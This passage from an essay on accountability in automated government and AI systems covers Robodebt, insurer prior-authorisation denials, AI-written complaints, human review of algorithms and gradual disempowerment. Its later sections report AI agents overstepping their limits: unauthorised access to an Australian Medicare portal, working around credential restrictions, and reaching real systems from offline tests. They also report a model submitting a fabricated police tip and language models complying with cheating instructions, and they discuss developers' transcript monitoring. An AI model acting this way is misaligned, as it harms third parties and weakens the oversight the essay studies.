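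A lawyer inside the tax authority had warned in 2017 that it was acting wrongly and ought to compensate parents, but her memo had as little effect as Taylor's email. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament eventually forced an inquiry, and the whole government resigned over its report in January 2021. Even this penalty was smaller than it looked, because voters returned the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, two months later.

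The three scandals involved quite different software. MiDAS made findings by itself, Robodebt applied a crude formula, and the Dutch model only selected cases. In all three, the government presumed fraud and required people with little money or time to disprove it.

### Officials who no longer meet anyone

Two Dutch scholars described the underlying change long before these scandals. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined how the Netherlands handed out student grants and traffic fines. They distinguished three kinds of agency:

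- In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and use their own judgement to apply the rules.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer leads them through the questions and largely determines the answer.
- In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the cases. The remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer the public's questions about it.

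In a system-level bureaucracy, judgement moves to the designers, who settle what a law's vague words mean when they turn it into code. Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since software treats like cases alike and a clerk can't favour a friend. They also worried that designers were in effect making law without a legislature's supervision, and that rigid rules would be harsh in cases nobody had foreseen.

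Automation separates the person who sees the harm from the person who can prevent it. A clerk who knows that a student's summer job ended in February can decide not to calculate the debt. When a program calculates it instead, the programmer who could prevent it never meets the student, and the help-line clerk who talks to the student has no power to stop it. Robodebt's online service worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer calls. One of its workers told the commission about listening to several suicide attempts over the phone. The harm affected these workers badly, but they couldn't switch off averaging.

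One of the commission's recommendations addresses this separation by having senior executives spend some time in front-line jobs, which would give the people with power a little of the clerk's experience.

Other scholars think computers give officials more room for judgement. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe a long debate over whether technology curtails officials' discretion or helps them use it well. Those who think it helps expect software to handle routine cases and leave officials more time for difficult ones. Goldsmith and Yang think AI mostly moves discretion around within an organisation rather than adding or removing it, and that the result depends on the task. They cite a Spanish system that warns civil servants about irregularities in public contracts and leaves the decision to them. They also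 cite a study of Dutch subsidies in which the computer recorded what social workers had decided but not how much discretion they had used, so an overseer who read only that record would have missed relevant information.

Automation helps only if officials have the time and authority to depart from the software's suggestions. Robodebt was meant to save money by doing without those officials.

### Denials that patients don't appeal

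American health insurers make far more decisions than any of these agencies. Many require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. These insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

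About 470,000 refusals led to an appeal, and insurers reversed roughly 380,000 of them. The 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed stood without another review. Some of those may also have been mistaken, and the table shows how much their number matters.

| Share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would have reversed | Total refusals that were reversible | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
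| None | 0.4 million | 9% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 27% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 45% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed refusals | 3.3 million | 81% |

The truth probably lies between the first row and the last. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they accept are presumably sounder on average. But patients may also give up because they are very ill, don't know they can appeal or find a different treatment. A reversal doesn't prove the insurer made a mistake, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents the doctor supplied later.

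High success rates on appeal suggest that too few people complain. If complaining were easy, people would also appeal weak cases, and more of them would lose. This inference is uncertain, because the people who almost appealed may have much weaker cases than those who did. Low appeal rates also don't always go with high success. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, patients and providers appealed 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation refusals in 2022 and won only 28.7 per cent of those appeals.

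An insurer also loses very little when it loses an appeal. Suppose it wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment to 1,000 patients, and 115 of them appeal and win. The insurer pays for 115 treatments that it owed anyway and keeps the $885,000 it owed the other patients. Wrongful refusals would be unprofitable only if each successful appeal cost it about $7,700 more. Insurers have other reasons to be careful, including the cost of handling appeals and the risk that patients and doctors will leave. But an appeal that only restores what the patient should have had provides almost no K, and in this respect insurers are in the same position as the Australian department at the tribunal.

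The newest figures are for 2025, and insurers published them under a rule that requires them to report their own results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than the 2024 data and weight them differently, so they don't show that refusals rose or that appeals became less successful. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figure for the share of refusals appealed is still from 2024. Without that number, a company that reports approving 0 per cent of appeals may have rejected all of them or received none.

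Success also depends on who hears the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other markets KFF studied have no automatic medical review from outside, and insurers there reversed a smaller share of appealed refusals, at 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. Government inspectors have suggested that insurers take the first appeal more seriously when they know an outsider may check it. If so, this alarm works partly through anticipation, as McCubbins and Schwartz expected.

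None of these data identify which refusals involved AI. KFF thinks technology, including AI, helps explain why the median decision now takes about a day, but fast decisions can be good or bad. Appeals rose from 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while insurers were adopting these tools. So the totals show no sign that automation has discouraged patients from complaining, though they could easily hide a problem with particular treatments. Medicare is testing the collection of more detailed data, which it expects to require from all plans in 2027.

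### Lawsuits, and a pilot that pays for savings

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined requests for care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, refused 10.9 per cent of these requests in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase, but the pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in those years.

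The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They alleged that the company had cut off nursing care by relying on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care, and had overridden the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the program helps plan care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contract, because its policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge also excused the families from first completing Medicare's long appeals process. Another lawsuit accuses the insurer Cigna of having doctors reject insurance claims in batches, on a computer's recommendation, without reading them.

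The complaint against UnitedHealth put nH Predict's error rate at 90 per cent because insurers reversed that share of the refusals that patients appealed. This estimate has the problem described in the table above, because the same complaint said that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and the success rate among so few people can't establish the error rate for everyone else. A lawsuit can still make the insurer disclose how it uses the program, which individual appeals never did.

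In January 2026 Medicare began WISeR, a six-year pilot that extends prior authorisation to more treatments in traditional Medicare in six states. The added treatments include skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, which officials consider vulnerable to fraud or waste. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, and clinicians must approve any refusal. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

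A company paid this way earns more when it refuses more, and suffers none of the harm if a patient goes without treatment. Robodebt's debt collectors also worked on commission. Medicare adjusts the payments based on quality measures and lets providers resubmit a refused request as often as they like, so a careless company can lose some of its earnings. Whether this is enough to discourage wrongful refusals depends on how many wrongly refused patients persist, and providers in traditional Medicare have so far appealed few refusals. The pilot may still save money on treatments that don't help patients, but its design makes it hard to tell those savings from savings on treatments that patients needed and gave up on.

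### When AI writes the complaint

Patients and consumers can use AI as well. An appeal letter that cites the right clause of a policy and the relevant medical studies might take a doctor's office an hour or more to write, but a language model can draft one in a minute. If most people don't complain because it's hard, making it easier should raise q.

The best evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator that forwards complaints to financial companies and publishes many of them. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), analysed 687,241 complaints filed between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated the overall AI-written share, without classifying individual complaints, by comparing word frequencies with those typical of human and AI writing. By late 2024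 the share was about 18 per cent. It was 19.9 per cent in areas where fewer people had university degrees and 17.4 per cent elsewhere. If the same pattern holds among the individuals who complained, AI may be helping people who would otherwise have found it hardest to write a formal letter.

In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 CFPB complaints and found that companies were more likely to offer relief when the complaint was probably AI-written. But people who use AI may also have stronger cases or be more persistent, and detectors make mistakes. Shin and Kim therefore ran experiments in which participants judged complaints with the same content, some of them improved by a language model. Participants found the improved ones more persuasive.

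The experiments support the idea that good writing itself helps a complaint succeed, but they don't show that companies will pay out more overall. If a bank's staff refund the customers who write the clearest letters, a complainant who uses AI may get a refund that would otherwise have gone to someone who doesn't, and the advantage will disappear once everyone's letter is clear.

Several services now write health insurance appeals, including Fight Health Insurance, which is free, and Claimable, which charges a fee. Claimable has reported winning around 80 per cent of its appeals, about the same as the success rate for all Medicare Advantage appeals. Claimable's customers have different insurers and conditions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the service's main contribution may be getting people to appeal at all. If AI doubled the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage from 11.5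 to 23 per cent and two-thirds of the additional appeals succeeded, over 300,000 more patients a year would get treatment that their insurer had refused.

AI might also help overseers to read what agencies produce. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American government has been in a trap since the 1880s. Agencies need experts for complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public then can't follow what the experts do. Legal requirements to keep records and give reasons were meant to help, but they accumulated until they also made government harder to understand. For example, a recent revision of one air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

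Caputo proposes using AI to translate such material, pick out the assumptions that matter and let outsiders with few resources question a huge record. Agencies would also have to document each AI system they use and go through a public process before making any model change that amounts to a rule change. He distinguishes understanding why an agency made a decision from knowing who is responsible for it, and considers both necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

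AI can help people understand a record only if they have it and want to know what is in it. In the case of Robodebt, a modern language model could have read every tribunal ruling in an afternoon and reported how many rejected averaging. But the tribunal hadn't published the rulings, and the officials who had access to them already understood the problem.

### Too many complaints to read

If complaining takes no effort, more people will complain when they have a weak case or none. Suppose 100 people have a strong case against an agency and 900 have a weak one. When a complaint takes a day to write, 20 people from each group send one, so half the letters make a strong case. When it takes a minute, 90 people with strong cases write and so do 450 with weak ones, so only a sixth of the letters make a strong case. An office that can read 100 letters used to read all 40 and find the 20 strong ones.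 It now reads 100 of the 540 at random and finds about 17 strong ones, even though more than four times as many people with strong cases have complained.

Something like this has happened to the volunteers who maintain curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices. They used to pay people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5 per cent of that year's reports identified a real flaw. Checking a plausible but false report could occupy several people for hours. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Better models may write more accurate reports, but somebody still has to check them.

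Complaints to public bodies have risen, but the cause is less certain. The CFPB received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and about 3.2 million in 2024. Most were about credit reports, and credit repair companies submit complaints in bulk, which they could do before language models existed. Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, has partly blamed AI tools for a steep increase in its caseload. Neither body has shown how many sound complaints it now misses, so there is stronger evidence of overload than of resulting harm.

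When messages take little effort to send, fake ones can also discredit genuine ones. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments when it proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side had used simple software to submit 7.7 million. Fakes on this scale give officials an excuse to ignore the number of comments entirely, just as the Supreme Court in Cameron and Gordon's account learns to ignore a judge who dissents too often.

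A fee or a longer form would reduce the number of complaints, but it would also deter people who have only recently become able to complain, with AI's help. Checking that each complainant is a real person who received the decision would stop mass fakes but not weak complaints from real people. An agency could also use AI to group similar complaints, since a thousand letters about the same fault need only one investigation. The Australian tribunal's rulings against averaging would have been easy to group because they all dealt with the same method of calculation, but the department had no system for looking at them together.

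## Who notices the harm when AI agents do the work?

People could complain about Robodebt because they had received a letter demanding money. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and can act on outside systems, may do harm without anyone receiving such a letter. Someone closer to the agent then has to notice the harm, such as the person who gave it the task, the person who checks its work or the company that keeps its records.

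### Cheating through a machine

Most people dislike lying for money, even when they could get away with it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether they mind less when a machine tells the lie. In the first experiment, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent per point. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60. The researchers paid whatever a participant reported, so cheating brought no penalty. Both terms on the right of the rule B > sC + qK were therefore close to zero, and only a sense of duty, which the rule leaves out, could keep people from cheating.

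Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it.

| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
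| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More participants cheated when they had to spell out less. To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the machine to report, for example, a six after rolling a one. Participants could get the same effect by turning a dial towards profit, without mentioning a false report. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness lets people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and those who did were about as dishonest as before.

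It is less certain that these people felt less responsible. The researchers asked about moral emotions in all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern. They also hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules. Such rules leave no room for vagueness, so delegating may also weaken restraint for some other reason. The dial's seven settings probably made it easy to cheat a little, but the main results held when the researchers measured how much people cheated instead of whether they did.

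Because people often instruct AI in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. Another experiment used a tax game in which hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than humans (85 per cent).

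Human agents followed instructions to cheat as much as possible only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. Language models followed such instructions about 60 per cent of the time in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. A dishonest manager who replaces staff with software may therefore no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

Warnings made the models comply less often. The most effective warning came at the end of the user's own instructions and explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair was less effective. But people can prohibit a specific misdeed only if they have thought of it first. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may refuse more or less often.

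The experiments also involved strangers and stakes of a few cents, and the die game had no obvious victim. A manager who sets a sales target for an AI agent, by contrast, has customers and a reputation to lose. Köbis and colleagues add that such a manager could be easier to catch, because machines may leave more evidence than human subordinates do. Their results show that people readily let a machine cheat when nobody will hold them responsible, so much then depends on whoever checks the work.

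### The official who signs off

Many governments require a person to check what software decides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without reviewing them. Officials who do review them often judge badly. London police using live facial recognition overestimated how often its matches were correct by a factor of three. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake with software that estimates a defendant's risk of offending, often detaining people it recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer doesn't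 reliably help, and has sometimes led people to trust wrong answers more.

Green thinks this happens because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. However, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the research concerns tools that produce a score or a match, whereas an AI agent may produce hours of work for somebody to check.

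Reviewers who can't catch errors may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

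Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people using it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The detective could have investigated more thoroughly but had no say in whether the department used the software, so the penalty, K in the rule, fell on somebody who couldn't change the policy.

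A crumple zone can be harder to recognise than an accountability sink. The guest at the hotel desk knows that nobody there can help, but when a police department disciplines a detective, the public may think the department has dealt with the problem.

### Spotting an error and losing by it

A useful reviewer must be able to spot an error and have a reason to look for one. Most experiments test only the ability to spot errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was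 sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answers.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for skill and other differences.

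Cadets also paid attention to how well others had tested the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that it had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. The public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in technology and decision-making explains the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task. They correctly identified 77 per cent of practice aircraft, against 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The statistical adjustment for skill may not remove all of that advantage. The public survey also took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, by which time people had heard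 much more about AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but that figure is probably misleading. If it were right, excessive distrust would be a bigger problem than excessive trust. However, the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected any advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with advice in total, and the analysis contains 516.

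Nobody in this experiment lost anything by being wrong. Cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, however many aircraft they misidentified. Kahn and colleagues think cadets have a reason to learn to use such systems well, because they may one day depend on them in combat. That would be a form of cost-bearing, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of training or of the kind of person who applies to West Point.

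Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which Green lists among the few procedures that seem to improve people's use of algorithms. An official who sees the software's answer first, and has many more to approve in a short time, may do worse than either group.

Reviewers can have less incentive to look for mistakes as software improves. Suppose software makes one mistake in 50 decisions, checking a decision takes ten minutes, and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes she checks. She spends about 17 hours for each mistake she catches. If better software makes one mistake in 500, each catch takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A reviewer who loses nothing by missing a mistake has little reason to keep looking that long. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this, in which people made more errors of misplaced trust when automation was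 consistently accurate. Checking less may be sensible if mistakes are rarer and no more harmful, but a bored reviewer may check less even when the mistakes are more harmful.

Reviewers who suffer for mistakes have a reason to look for them, but may still be unable to find them. The pilots of Flight 447 had their own lives at stake, and they died with everyone else on board. Danger can also make judgement worse. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

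Punishment can also make reviewers cautious in only one direction. A judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime. If the judge detains someone who would not have committed a crime, nobody will know the detention was unnecessary. This could help explain why American judges override recommendations to release people, although the studies Green cites don't establish the judges' motives.

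### A breach the victim didn't notice

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. Services Australia, which operates the portal and succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, learned of the breach from OpenAI 12 weeks later.

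Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show where the time went.

| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
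| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. The government might have reacted sooner if OpenAI had contacted someone senior instead of emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation for its delay in disclosing the breach. The company found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old test and training runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had complained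 about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

The direct effects seem to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

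Services Australia might have failed to notice even if the copied records had been more sensitive, because copying sensitive records can be as hard to notice as copying harmless ones. The original file stays in place, so nothing goes missing. Someone searching the agency's computer logs might have found the access, but patients could hardly have complained about a copy they didn't know existed.

### A tip from nobody

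A month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police form for information about the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

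Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms. Unlike the cheats in the die game, nobody at Anthropic asked for a lie, but the instructions had the same weakness as a warning that covers only some misdeeds. The people who wrote them didn't know which pages the model would visit, so nothing prompted them to think about a murder inquiry.

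Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter marked the tip as spam before any detective saw it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police still objected to the roughly two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, and pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

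If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have wasted days on it. But the message read as if a person had written it, so they would probably have blamed a mistaken witness or a prankster. They would have noticed the harm but been unable to trace it to Anthropic. In the Medicare case, the agency didn't notice anything. So complaints added nothing to q in either case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on an outside server and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or a special credential. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security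 incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

### Records that only the developer can read

In these cases, the developers' records linked the harm to its cause. The company that would suffer the penalty K could therefore largely determine q by choosing how hard to search its records and whom to tell. Under Robodebt, the victims at least knew about their debts, whether or not the department wanted them to. A heavier penalty might even backfire by giving developers more reason not to look, unless the law requires them to report incidents or makes concealment worse for them than disclosure.

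Both companies eventually disclosed what they found, including details that embarrassed them. They may have acted on principle, wanted to protect their reputations, or feared that somebody else would find out. But we know about these cases because the companies disclosed them, so we can't use them to estimate how many incidents developers have missed or kept quiet about.

Even a developer that wants to find such incidents can overlook them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling transcripts to share with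 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had likewise found the Australian breach while following up another incident. At both companies, an unusual event prompted people to examine records they already had.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to read them all. The company instead scanned them automatically for signs of internet access, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million, and used Claude to review those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

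The search found all four known incidents, but this is only slightly reassuring. If each detection were independent, a search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

Claude had nothing to lose if it missed an incident, but that matters less for a searcher than for an overseer. A searcher, like a smoke alarm, is useful if it detects a problem and alerts someone who does have a stake. Here the people it alerts work for the developer, and acting on a warning may delay their own work. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

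## Would a state that needs fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers still answer to them?

People who discover that their government is harming them need a way to make it stop. They can vote against it, sue it, or withhold something it needs, such as their work, taxes or obedience. If AI systems did the work, taxes on AI companies funded the government and machines kept order, people might have nothing left to withhold, even if they knew exactly what their government was doing to them.

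In the rule B > sC + qK, a state's needing fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers would lower K, the penalty. Suppose again that a government gains 10 from a policy that does 100 of harm, and bears a twentieth of the harm itself. Excellent records have raised q, the chance that somebody traces and reports the harm, to 0.9. If strikes, tax evasion and desertion would cost the government 20, the right side of the rule comes to 23 and the government drops the policy. If they would cost it only 4, the right side comes to 8.6 and the government keeps the policy. Even perfect information, a q of 1, would raise that total only to 9, still less than the government's gain of 10.

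### Why governments might stop listening

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they can't function without citizens' labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. This dependence may matter more than voting, and it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

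AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If AI produces much of a country's output, it will also generate much of the tax revenue, so the government will gain less from having skilled and productive citizens. AI can help the government watch the population and may eventually police it. It may also draft and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

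This could happen without anyone planning it, because a government that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind rival states that don't, and software costs less than clerks and doesn't take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues think the early results might look good, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A government would also lose less by taking away people's rights, because those people would contribute less to it. In the worst case, the state would pursue its own survival and treat its citizens as a nuisance.

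Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that businesses and governments would keep each other in check. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of those profits lobbying against rules that would protect them.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a state that taxes wages has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts, because it earns more when its citizens are educated and productive. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, they argue, that return disappears. They think the state's incentive to invest would weaken even if some jobs survived because people prefer a human to do them. Parents may still want a human teacher, for example, but the government would have less reason to fund the school.

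Drago and Laine named the problem after the resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and worse government. But people can have little influence over a government and still get money from it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly all of them early and use cheap drones against the rest.

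Both arguments depend on AI replacing people across most of the economy. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, a state that taxes wages will have more reason to look after them. Both arguments are also based on incentives, which don't fully determine what a government will do. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, but expect the incentives to outweigh them in the long run.

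### Orders that people can refuse

If taxpayers stop cooperating, a government can try to force them, but it needs soldiers, police and officials who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways these people restrain it. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals or whole units can also refuse a particular order.

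In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers. His refusal wasn't enough because the government could find somebody else to give the order and enough soldiers to follow it.

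Automation would make replacements easier to find. Suppose a ruler can spend $100 million a year to buy the loyalty of the security forces. Shared among 100,000 soldiers and police, that is $1,000 each. If machines do most of the work and only 100 operators remain, it is $1 million each, and the ruler can also choose and watch those 100 much more carefully. But each operator who refused would disable a larger part of the force, so some check would remain until the last operator was gone.

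Drones took the pilot out of danger, but a person could still decline to fire. A fully autonomous weapon removes that person. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did, although games played for a few cents are weak evidence of how a military system would respond to an order to fire on a crowd. Developers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the machines' training would then decide which orders counted as unlawful, and a government might control the training too.

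Obedience has advantages, because soldiers who can refuse to fire on protesters can also refuse to obey an elected government, and officials with discretion can use it to favour friends or block a law. Human forces also don't guarantee lawful government. The American boat strikes continued past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution even though people planned, launched and supervised them. The check that automation would remove is therefore unreliable, but it matters most in emergencies, when courts and elections may have stopped working.

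### States that live on oil

No state has replaced most of its workers with AI, so nobody can test these arguments directly. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their people.

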